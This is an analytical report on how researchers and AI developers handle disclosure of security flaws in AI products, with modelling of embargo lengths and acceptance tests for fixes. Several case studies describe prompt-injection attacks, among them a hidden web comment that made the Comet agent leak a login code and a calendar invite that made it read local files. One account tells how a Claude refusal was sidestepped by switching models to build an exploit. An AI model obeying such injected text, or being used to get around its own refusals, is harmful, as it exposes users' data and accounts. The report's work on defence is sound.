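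Not all of the month's posts were a response to slow or hostile answers, though. Rehberger had first thought of such a series more than two years earlier, and was speaking at conferences that August. The series also includes flaws that developers had dealt with. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists two posts on the coding agent Amp with "Fixed" in their titles. For these companies, a good response didn't prevent publication, but it meant that users had a fix by the time the post appeared.

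The Eurostar case is more purely about communication. Pen Test Partners, a UK security company, found four weaknesses in the train operator's customer chatbot, including a way around its content controls. It reported them on June 11, 2025 to the address in Eurostar's disclosure policy and wrote again on June 18. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, neither message got an answer. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that on July 7 the researchers reached the company's head of security on LinkedIn, who directed them to the disclosure program they had already used. Eurostar had outsourced that program around the time the report came in, and then had no record of the report.

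Pen Test Partners says that during these exchanges a Eurostar security executive suggested the firm's persistence could look like blackmail. Ross Donald, who leads the firm's core testing team, replied in a blog post that blackmail requires a threat and that they had made none. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email. Eurostar told City AM that it reviews all reports carefully, that the chatbot had no access to other systems, and that no sensitive customer data was at risk.

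A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems, supported Eurostar on the last point, arguing on the site mldangelo that most of the findings were expected model behavior or room for improvement, and that one was a minor web bug. If so, Eurostar might have prevented the story by saying that in June.

Despite all this, Pen Test Partners waited until December 22 to publish, more than six months after its first report and after Eurostar had fixed at least some of the problems. Even then, Donald said the firm didn't know whether anyone had been tracking the issue or whether Eurostar had fixed everything. Eurostar was lucky, because the firm could reasonably have published in the summer.

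### Disputed verdicts: ChatGPT, Claude and the Model Context Protocol

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what appeared to be another person's medical information. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the Bugcrowd activity log. A reviewer closed the first report as "not reproducible", said it lacked the information needed to replicate the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a related report, which reviewers marked as a duplicate, and then a third with "URGENT" in the title.

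After a broader internal review, the case was reopened with a message that there was a real technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, and the report received the highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward.

The first reviewer had a difficult job because language models often invent convincing details, and a made-up patient record can look identical to a leaked one to the user. Uzonyi argues that repeating the prompt can't show whether a record is real, and that somebody has to compare the output with the company's own records before closing such a report. That seems right, and only the developer can make that comparison. It is still uncertain what Uzonyi saw. According to the paper's abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data was authentic, but according to a statement elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI did not confirm this or that the content included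 personal information.

Uzonyi held off on going public despite strong reasons to do so, since two reports had been unsuccessful and somebody's medical records were apparently at stake. When Uzonyi asked for a publication timeline after the fix, OpenAI replied that it was still analyzing the issue and approved only one sentence, saying that the researcher had submitted a report and received an award. Uzonyi prepared the paper but marked it as not for release without written approval, citing the program's disclosure and legal protection terms. The report has since appeared on Bugcrowd as disclosed.

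On October 25, 2025, Rehberger reported through HackerOne that a malicious document could make Anthropic's Claude upload a user's private files to an attacker's account. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger then published the findings. By October 30, Anthropic had told Rehberger that such data theft was within the program's scope and that it should not have closed the report. It blamed a "process hiccup", according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025).

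Anthropic answered quickly but wrongly, and the whole episode took less than a week. The correction came only after publication, which unfortunately gives researchers a reason to go public. Anthropic might have reversed the decision on a private appeal, but nobody can now know.

The last dispute is harder because the developer stood by its verdict. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, is an open standard that lets AI models connect to outside tools and data. Software built with it can start programs on the computer where it runs. The security company OX Security found many products in which an outsider could influence which program started, and so take over the machine. OX Security asked Anthropic to restrict this in the protocol itself, believing that the change would protect every product at once.

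According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic declined, calling the behavior "expected" and the design a secure default. It held that developers who build on the protocol are responsible for checking what they pass to it. This position is defensible, because many programming tools can run other programs, and people usually blame the application that lets strangers choose the command. Other companies answered similarly. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Cursor as saying that its users must approve such a change, while Google described a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool with no fix planned in the near term. The blog is scathing about these replies, and adds that Anthropic changed its security guidance after the report to advise caution with this feature.

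OX Security told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and says Anthropic raised no objection. This was consistent with Anthropic's position that the behavior was expected. But the people most at risk were users of other companies' products. OX Security lists ten such products, only three of which had a patch at publication. It had contacted many of the affected projects itself, through more than 30 separate disclosures. Anthropic could have maintained that the behavior was expected and still asked OX Security to wait a few more weeks for the sake of those users.

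Anthropic also may not have been able to change the protocol alone, since Tom's Hardware notes that it had donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation the previous December. OX Security sells protection against this kind of flaw, so it had a commercial reason to describe the problem as large and to publish it. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but courteous replies from Anthropic were unlikely to remove that motive.

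### How far bad answers cause early publication

Almost everything known about these cases comes from researchers who eventually published. They choose which emails to quote, and a company's press statement is rarely as detailed as a researcher's timeline. Asking the companies directly doesn't help much. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of disclosure at top German companies, received only eight completed questionnaires from them.

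Uneventful cases also attract less attention. In February 2026, Check Point's *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described serious flaws in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and said that Check Point had worked closely with Anthropic's security team after reporting them. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a way to steal secret keys through Claude Code's GitHub integration. Anthropic had already blocked the attack in an update. Neither account describes a dispute. There must be many more cases that nobody wrote up, so we can't tell from the well-known disputes how often disclosure goes wrong.

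These two reports allow a rough comparison within one company. Anthropic accepted the flaws that Check Point and Microsoft reported, and the details came out after it had worked on them. It rejected the reports from Rehberger and OX Security, whose details came out without the fix the researchers wanted. This fits the idea that rejection leads to early publication, but it also fits the idea that companies tend to accept flaws they can fix and reject those built into the design. If so, the difficulty of fixing the flaw causes both the rejection and the lack of a fix. Willison's observation about the Month of AI Bugs also supports this second explanation.

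Pen Test Partners and Uzonyi received some of the worst answers described here and still waited, one apparently out of professional habit and the other because of the bounty terms. Other researchers publish before a fix however well the developer behaves. Project Zero's deadline applies to prompt and polite companies too. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) points out that in research on language models, posting a paper to an open repository is itself public disclosure. An academic team rushing to meet a conference deadline may release an attack without giving the developer's emails much thought, or without having contacted the developer at all.

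Researchers complain most about slow and unexplained answers, and a substantial minority have published after a missed date. However, neither the surveys nor the cases compare similar flaws that received different answers, so they don't cleanly test whether such answers lead to early publication. In the AI cases, the speed of the reply mattered less than one might expect. Researchers waited six months despite Eurostar's silence and accusation, while publication followed within days of Anthropic's prompt rejection.

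This suggests that a developer with limited staff should use any spare time first to check rejections. A second reviewer should read every report before anyone closes it, particularly if it alleges a leak of private data or if the only reason for closing it is that it belongs to another team. The reviewer should also keep the report open if the company would mind seeing the details published the next morning.

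## How long a flaw should stay secret

Most disagreements over a disclosure date come from different guesses about who else might know of the flaw. Once a developer has accepted a report, both sides would therefore do better to discuss possible attackers before negotiating the number of days, which is where they usually start.

Publication tells everyone about a flaw, including attackers who would never have found it themselves. Delay protects users from those attackers but not from the ones who already know, and it leaves users unwarned. Someone who knows that an AI assistant's desktop app leaves login keys readable, for example, can delete the app until the fix arrives. Delay also lets the developer put off the fix.

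The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on rediscovery, where someone else independently finds a flaw that is still secret. The danger is that an attacker finds it and tells nobody. If another honest researcher finds it, the developer just gets a duplicate report.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that on every day of the embargo there is the same small chance, *h*, that an attacker finds the flaw. The chance that no attacker has found it after *T* days is e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. The chance that at least one has is therefore

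1 − e^(−*hT*)

Nobody knows *h*, the daily rate of hostile rediscovery, for a particular flaw. If it were 1%, the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw would be about 26% within 30 days and 59% within 90. If it were 5%, those chances would be about 78% and 99%.

The same reasoning helps with extensions. Suppose the disclosure deadline arrives and the fix is still *d* days away. If the researcher publishes anyway, any attacker can use the flaw for all *d* days, although users at least know about it. If the researcher waits, and no attacker has the flaw yet, users are safe until one finds it. An attacker who finds it on day *t* of the extension can use it for the remaining *d* − *t* days, while users know nothing. To get the average length of this hidden exposure, add up, over each day of the extension, the chance that an attacker has found the flaw by then:

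∫₀^*d* (1 − e^(−*ht*)) d*t* = *d* − (1 − e^(−*hd*))/*h*

| Days from deadline to fix | Public exposure without an extension | Average hidden exposure at 1% a day | Average hidden exposure at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 days | 0.2 days | 1.1 days |
| 14 | 14 days | 0.9 days | 3.9 days |
| 30 | 30 days | 4.1 days | 14.5 days |
| 60 | 60 days | 14.9 days | 41.0 days |

A short extension adds little hidden exposure, but the exposure grows faster than the extension's length. At 1% a day, a 60-day extension is about four times as long as a 14-day one but adds about sixteen times as much hidden exposure. The part of the formula after the minus sign, (1 − e^(−*hd*))/*h*, is the average number of days of protection that secrecy provides. However long the embargo lasts, this average stays below 1/*h*, which is 100 days at 1% a day and 20 days at 5%.

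Hidden exposure is also always shorter than public exposure, whatever numbers go into the formula. If only days of exposure mattered, researchers should grant every extension, which is a reason to examine closely what the formula leaves out.

### What the model leaves out

Publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves. In the 14-day case at 5% a day, publishing becomes the better choice if the warning prevents more than about 72% of the harm. At 1% a day, the warning would have to prevent about 93%. Those thresholds assume that a day of attacks does the same harm whether the flaw is secret or public. That probably favors publication too much, because one attacker who knows a secret flaw usually does less damage than the many who learn of it from an announcement. How much harm a warning prevents depends largely on what users can do. Switching off an agent's access to email, for example,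 removes nearly all the risk from a malicious message, but only for people who hear the warning and act on it.

The figures in the table also hold only if no attacker found the flaw before the deadline. At a 1% chance of discovery a day, there is a 59% chance that an attacker has found it after 90 days. Allowing for this raises the average hidden exposure during a 14-day extension from 0.9 days to 8.7. Evidence that nobody has attacked lowers that figure, and a developer that runs the product on its own servers can look for such evidence in its logs. "We searched the logs back to the day of your report and found no sign of this" is therefore a much better argument for more time than "we have no reason to believe anyone is exploiting it", which a company could truthfully say without having looked.

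Fixes also run late. If a fix promised in 14 days takes 28, the average hidden exposure at 5% a day grows from 3.9 days to 12.9. A researcher who agrees to wait for the fix without setting a date has put no limit on the delay.

The most serious omission is the developer's incentive to work quickly. The formula treats *d* as fixed, but the developer partly controls it by deciding how many engineers to assign. A developer that expects an extension whenever it asks has less reason to hurry with this flaw or the next one. A researcher who refuses an extension may expose users of one product for two weeks and still protect more people in the long run, if the refusal makes other fixes arrive sooner. Economists have studied whether developers respond this way.

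### Whether disclosure makes developers faster

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) presents a mathematical model in which a body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the developer then decides when to release the patch. Left to itself, the developer usually releases the patch later than would be best for society. In practice, this might happen because the developer pays for the engineering while its customers suffer most of the damage. The best policy in the model is to shorten the secrecy period so that the developer hurries, and sometimes the patch then comes out on the day of disclosure.

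In the 2008 model, a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch, although developers often argue that hurried patches are bad. The model accounts for this argument by letting the developer choose the patch's quality as well as its date. It also covers workarounds, which some users can apply without waiting for a patch. Workarounds justify an even shorter period, but they can sometimes increase the total harm, because the users who can apply them make things worse for those who can't.

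Real developers may not behave like the one in the equations. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compiled patch dates from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. For example, a developer with a 1% chance of finishing on any given day would take a median of about ten weeks, and one with a 2.5% chance would take about four. Developers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than makers of closed software. Developers were slower when the disclosure didn't come from CERT/CC, which is less encouraging for a lone researcher.

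This is good evidence that publication speeds up patches, but users were exposed while the developers rushed to write them. A deadline is supposed to speed up patches through the threat of publication alone. The main evidence that this works is Project Zero's record of fixes within 90 days, which may partly reflect the team's fame.

It is less clear that pressure leads companies to write safer software to begin with. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an older and more sceptical paper, reported no good data showing that embarrassment has this effect, and cited some anecdotes of companies that didn't respond to it. The later finding on patches doesn't settle this, because a company can fix flaws faster without making fewer of them.

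Publication also has a measurable downside. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. But the total volume of attacks was about the same, so they mostly came earlier. Earlier attacks are bad for users if they come before the fix, but matter much less if users have already installed it. The effect was stronger when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to keep up.

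### How often people found the same flaw before AI

The economic arguments for and against secrecy require at least a rough estimate of *h*. Early evidence was thin. In a Cambridge dissertation, Ozment found "strong anecdotal evidence" that people working independently do find the same vulnerabilities. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, later concluded that such collisions were rare. Flashpoint, a security intelligence company, objected that RAND's rate seemed much too low and that nobody could check it because the data were closed.

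In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the overall rediscovery rate in their data at 12.7%, above the earlier range of 1% to 9%. The rate varied by product, from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017 to 21.9% for its Android operating system between 2016 and 2017.

These percentages can be roughly converted to daily rates. If all of that 12.7% had happened within 90 days, *h* would have been about 0.15% a day, and a 14-day extension would have meant less than four hours of hidden exposure on average. At rates like these, a 90-day embargo was fairly safe.

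The conversion may be very inaccurate for attackers, who don't tell anyone when they rediscover a flaw. The daily chance of rediscovery also wasn't constant. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscovery took place in the first month after the original disclosure. The flaws not rediscovered in that month may have been harder to find, in which case a late extension would be safer than the formula implies. Alternatively, developers may have fixed most of the flaws by then, leaving few to rediscover.

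### How AI has shortened secrecy

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Finding flaws also takes less expertise. Otto (2026) describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention, according to a comment that Willison (2026) quotes.

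There are also signs that more people are finding the same flaws. Anthropic says it has seen rediscovery become more common as models improve, though it gives no figure, because a bug that one model can find is one that another is increasingly likely to find too. In April 2026, Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was still under embargo.

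Lang was replying to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Bachmeyer (2026) went further in the same thread, arguing that developers should treat these flaws as already public. Working in secret takes extra time, so an embargo can delay the patch while an attacker with a similar tool may already have an exploit.

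A company called ROI AI disagreed, arguing that private reports let open-source teams work at their own pace, while publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and had not been told that any was a duplicate. That is weak evidence, because many projects now discard AI-written reports without replying, as Bachmeyer pointed out. Bachmeyer also suspected that the company's messages were AI-written advertising.

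Still, Bachmeyer's rule seems too broad. Duplicate reports are most likely for easy flaws, and a researcher who spent three weeks directing an AI model toward an obscure weakness may not have found an easy one. A developer can roughly estimate how easy a flaw is to find by giving a widely available AI model the same access to the product that an outsider has, asking it to look for flaws without saying where, and repeating this in fresh sessions. If the flaw turns up in four runs out of ten, attackers have probably found it or soon will. If it never turns up in fifty runs, an embargo may still keep it from attackers for weeks. The test can't prove that a flaw is safe, because attackers may have better tools or more patience. The developer should also run the test on a service that doesn't train on customers' data, because Stanley worries that AI services might learn embargoed details from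 one user and make them easier for others to find.

Secrecy also ends sooner after a fix. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what the developer repaired, then attack users who haven't installed the update. This used to take skilled work. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes exploit_agent, a program that Google's threat intelligence team found on an exposed server. The program compares popular web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit for the flaw it infers, and runs the exploit with no human involved. The server also held data from victims. Two months earlier, the team had said it hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that no time passes between patch and exploitation.

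The case of PaperCut, a print management company also covered in Riley's article, gives some support to both sides of the argument over secrecy. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in its software in late August 2026, before anyone had disclosed them, so secrecy was already failing to protect some customers. Within a day of disclosure, researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. By the fourth day, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations, probably with AI-built exploits. Disclosure warned PaperCut's customers, but it also seems to have brought them many more attackers.

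AI products that people install themselves face the same problem. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI pipelines, 20 hours after the flaw became public, and one in the programming notebook marimo after 9 hours, although nobody had released demonstration code. An AI service that runs on the developer's own servers is less exposed, because outsiders usually can't compare its code before and after a fix, though they can still compare its behavior.

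### The "rumour" argument

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who maintains software for the programming language OCaml, thinks attackers may need much less than a patch. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a private report that arrived in August about a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. The flaw, which someone had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable, could let outsiders reach files that a web server should keep from them.

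Before examining the fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for similar problems in the affected code. Claude refused because of its security safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws, and the agent produced a working exploit for a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then opened the fix to public review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes that matched the flaw.

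Madhavapeddy concludes from this that embargoes no longer give open-source projects much time. A vague question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten branch of the code could be enough to start somebody's agent looking for the flaw.

The probes in the story came after the fix was public, so they suggest that attackers watch code repositories, not that they can work from a hint. Websites also routinely receive probes for exposed files, and a count from the preceding weeks would help to show whether the timing was a coincidence. The agent's search is better evidence about hints. But Madhavapeddy already knew from the private report which code to search, what sort of flaw to ask for, and that there was something to find, whereas a real rumour might be wrong about all three.

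In an older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. The high success rate with descriptions supports Madhavapeddy, but withholding them prevented nearly all the attacks, so secrecy was still very effective against the AI of 2024. Models have improved enormously since then, and the gap has presumably narrowed, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with current models.

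Madhavapeddy also cites an industry estimate of the average time from a flaw's patch to its exploitation. This fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to below zero in 2024, and is now minus seven days, so exploitation begins on average a week before the patch. The average can include only flaws that somebody exploited. It shows that these flaws are often exploited before they are patched, but not how often an ordinary secret flaw leaks or gets rediscovered.

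Even the weaker version of the argument strengthens CERT/CC's warning about vague teasers. Both sides should agree early on what they may say and where the engineers will work on the fix.

### When a fix can't come quickly

Even though secrecy now fails so fast, economic theory offers only some support for cutting every embargo to a few days. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software companies, users and a hacker, in which disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply. AI makes that search cheaper, but the result means only that disclosure can be best under those conditions, and the hacker's costs have no effect on how long a repair takes.

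Project Zero consulted the companies that receive most of its reports before it decided to shorten its deadlines in steps. According to Silvanovich, they mainly objected that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while developers were still learning to work faster. They also expected engineers to prioritize flaws with the new deadline over more dangerous ones without it. Some companies might also stop trying if they had no hope of meeting the deadline. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has short-term benefits, although they are declining.

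If a fix takes 90 days and a new policy moves publication from day 90 to day 30, the flaw is public for 60 days before users get the fix. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding the flaw each day, keeping it secret for those 60 days would give users about 33 more days of safety on average, even allowing for the chance that an attacker found it in the first month. At 5% a day, they would gain only about four. The objection to short deadlines is therefore strong for obscure flaws in products that are slow to repair, but weak for flaws that any public AI model can find.

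Some fixes take a long time however hard the developer works. Anthropic is shortening its deadlines but will still negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Pesoli and colleagues argue, in a paper Madhavapeddy quotes, that the bottleneck for open-source maintainers has moved from finding flaws to checking, prioritizing and releasing the fixes. Craig-Wood reports that the wait for a CVE ID has grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so rclone now releases fixes before the ID arrives. A shorter deadline can make a company assign more engineers, but it may not speed up a volunteer who has nobody else to assign.

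Anthropic gives severe flaws less time than minor ones. Silvanovich's objection to such policies is that severity affects how much damage a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. In the simple model, doubling the harm doubles it for both choices, so the better choice stays the same. Severity is still a good reason for the developer to move engineers from other work, and a shorter deadline may encourage that.

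When a prompt injection flaw has no complete fix in sight, *d* is unknown, and no embargo can provide more than 1/*h* days of safety on average. A complete fix may never come, so the two sides should count the days to a mitigation instead. They should also consider whether an early warning would let users turn off the dangerous feature in the meantime. A warning about a jailbreak helps users much less, because they usually can't do anything about it. Other developers with similar models can use it, and the researcher can tell them privately.

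## Estimating how long an AI flaw takes to fix

A developer can't say how long a fix will take until it has decided what the fix is. For the same flaw, it might be able to switch off a feature within hours or need months to train a new model. A useful estimate therefore specifies the fix, lists the remaining steps and gives a date for each.

### The available remedies

| Remedy | Steps once engineers have reproduced the flaw | Usual main cause of delay |
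|---|---|---|
| Change code on the developer's servers | Find every route to the faulty code, change it, test it, release it in stages | Finding the other routes |
| Disable a feature | Check what depends on it, switch it off, tell customers | Deciding to do without it |
| Add a permission prompt | Choose which actions need approval, build the prompt, look for ways around it | Closing the ways around it |
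| Filter inputs or outputs | Collect attacks and harmless lookalikes, build the filter, measure its errors on both | Reducing wrongful refusals |
| Retrain the model | Collect examples, train, repeat the safety and quality tests, replace the old model | Testing the whole model again |
| Update software that users install | Change the code, release a new version, wait for users to install it | The patch gap |
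| Replace weights that people have downloaded | Release a safer version, warn everyone known to run the old one | Nobody can recall the copies |

Published timelines give some idea of how long fixes take, but each covers a single case, and most come from security companies that chose to write about it.

Fixes on the developer's own servers have taken months in some published cases, even though users don't have to install anything. Microsoft learned in January 2025 of EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker's emails draw data out of its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, and fixed it in May, according to BeyondMachines. Another Copilot flaw, Reprompt, took from August 2025 to January 2026 to fix, according to The Next Web. OpenAI was faster with ShadowLeak, which worked through an agent on its servers. The flaw was reported on June 18, 2025 and fixed by early August, according to The Record, although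 OpenAI didn't mark it as resolved until September 3.

Switching off a feature takes little engineering but can still take weeks. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that exposed private source code. GitHub stopped the attack by turning off all images in the chat. Nudge Security dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to August 14, so GitHub took between six and eleven weeks. It may have spent some of that time looking for a remedy that kept the images. Developers have reason to hesitate before removing a feature. Google takes the view in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that a feature open to abuse often needs protections instead.

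Sometimes most of the delay comes before anyone starts on a fix. On August 15, 2025, a researcher reported to Microsoft that clickable links in 365 Copilot's diagrams could leak data. Microsoft removed the links 42 days later. By Rewterz's dates, Microsoft took 24 of those days to validate the flaw, and Red Hot Cyber mentions early difficulties in reproducing it.

A permission prompt can be quick to add. In July 2025 Cursor took 13 days to make its coding tool ask for approval whenever someone changes the settings of a connected tool. Check Point Research, which had reported the flaw, confirmed that the fix worked. Closing every way around such a prompt can take much longer. Anthropic said in its bounty rules of May 2026 that it was working on a broader fix for bypasses of the prompt that Claude Code shows before it runs a command. It warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates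 if the broader fix was going to cover them, and it gave no date by which researchers could expect that fix.

A developer's work on software that users install may not end when it releases the fix. Koi, a security company, told Anthropic on December 26, 2025 that any website could send commands to Claude's Chrome extension, which has more than three million users. Anthropic confirmed the flaw the next day and released a corrected extension after 20 days. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because older versions remained exposed through a faulty component from another company, Arkose Labs. Arkose Labs heard about the problem on February 3 and fixed it in 16 days, and the case closed on day 60. If somebody had told Arkose Labs in December, all the work might have finished in January.

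Developers don't seem to publish how long a filter or a round of retraining takes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) comes closest. It describes how OpenAI trained an AI model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, used the successful attacks to train a more resistant agent, and released that agent to all Atlas users, but it doesn't give the number of weeks this took. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* describes the remedy for harmful content as "long-term, model-wide safety training", which doesn't help a researcher set a date. A developer's own release schedule is a better guide. If the next model is four months away, a flaw that needs retraining will probably last four months, and the developer should offer a date for an earlier mitigation.

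Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can't give a date for a complete fix because anyone can keep the flawed version. The developer can release a safer version and ask companies that host the model to switch to it or add a filter, then estimate when the main hosts will have protected their customers.

### Brave and Perplexity's Comet

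The browser maker Brave was developing its own browsing agent in 2025 when it looked at Comet, a rival AI browser from Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page that contained a hidden comment. The agent followed the comment's instructions and gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

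Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix on July 27. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. Brave's published timeline has no entry for the following two weeks. On August 11 Brave gave one week's notice of publication, and when it retested on August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone. It published its findings 26 days after the report, on August 20. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

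Perplexity could say it fixed the flaw in two days, and Brave's August 13 test would support a figure of 19 days. The later tests suggest even 26 days weren't enough. Brave doesn't say how many attempts it made in any of its tests, so it's hard to tell whether the August 13 test missed something or used too narrow a range of attacks.

By October, Brave had found another way to attack Comet, through faint text in screenshots. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Brave reported the flaw on October 1, gave notice of publication the next day and published on October 21. The timeline for this flaw lists no fix.

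### Why "fixed" is hard to establish

To check a fix in conventional code, engineers can often run the researcher's demonstration once before the fix and once after it. That isn't enough with a language model, because its answers vary. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, say that when Google's staff can't reproduce a flaw, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the flaw appears only about once in a hundred tries. Fifty attempts would miss a flaw that rare about 61% of the time.

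Brown and Jaycox note that an issue may disappear and reappear as the model's training changes. A flaw that seems to be gone in March could return in May, even though nobody has changed the fix.

A filter that catches an email telling the agent to "forward all invoices" may miss a polite request to share the billing records with a new accountant. If the developer broadens the filter to catch both, it may also stop an employee from sending an invoice to a real accountant. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.5% of ordinary requests blocks 5,000 a day on a service that handles a million. The developer will then be tempted to loosen the filter, which may let the attack back in.

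Some fixes don't rely on the model's judgment. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a calendar invitation that could make Comet's agent read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. Perplexity changed the browser's code so that the agent can't open local files, whatever its instructions. It also made the agent ask for confirmation more often, which Zenity considers a softer boundary.

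Even the block took Perplexity two attempts. Zenity reported the flaw on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity issued its first patch on day 93. Four days later, Zenity found that another form of file address got around the patch, and moved its deadline from 90 days to 120. It confirmed the second patch on day 114. The work took much longer than Perplexity's two-day fix for Brave, partly because Perplexity did not contact Zenity about the flaw until day 43, but both sides could check the result.

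### An acceptance test

The developer and the researcher can settle much of this in advance by agreeing on an acceptance test, preferably before the engineers finish the fix. For an email agent that forwarded invoices to a stranger, the test might require:

- the reported email and nine variants, including paraphrases, other languages and text inside attachments, with four of the variants written by the researcher and kept from the engineers until the fix is ready;
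- 30 attempts at each, in fresh sessions, on the version that customers will use;
- no invoices sent to the attacker in any of the 300 attempts;
- no more than two wrongful refusals in 200 ordinary requests, some of which ask the agent to forward an invoice for a good reason.

Suppose that the agent passes, with zero successful attacks. If an attack really works with probability *p*, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

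(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. A single success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who sends the email to 10,000 people could succeed against as many as 100 of them. The bound is also an average over the ten versions of the attack, and 30 failures of one version are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10% for that version. The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If the model's settings make it answer identically every time, 30 copies of the same email amount to one attempt.

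The larger limitation is that the calculation covers only the attacks in the test, while a real attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. The researcher's hidden variants are worth including because the filter will fail on them if the engineers tuned it to the examples they had.

When a fix is in ordinary code, testing different routes of attack matters more than repeating the same one. Repeating Zenity's original attack 300 times would not have exposed the hole in Perplexity's first patch, because the hole was in a form of address that the attack didn't use. The developer should list the routes that its engineers and the researcher can think of, and try each a few times. Whatever the fix, the developer should keep the test and rerun it whenever it changes the model.

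The two sides should also agree that failing the test doesn't postpone publication indefinitely, or the developer could keep a flaw secret by never fully fixing it. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a developer to settle whether a single bug was fixed. This was especially difficult for code that the developer doesn't ship to users, and Silvanovich expects it to get harder as developers try remedies such as temporarily disabling code. Under its new policy, the team still tracks fixes and tells developers when one is missing, but whether a bug is fixed no longer affects the publication date. An acceptance test is still useful under a fixed deadline because the advisory can use the result to tell users accurately about the fix.

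### From the steps to a date

Suppose the developer of the email agent decides to add a permission prompt. Its engineers expect to spend 5 days reproducing the flaw and choosing the remedy, 8 days building and testing the prompt, and 2 days releasing it. The researcher needs 3 days for the acceptance test. The total is 18 days if everything works.

In both Comet cases, however, the first fix failed the researcher's retest. A careful developer would allow for one failure, adding perhaps 6 days to repair the prompt, 2 to release it and 3 to test it again, which raises the estimate from 18 days to 29. If the developer promises 18 days and the first fix fails, it will miss its date.

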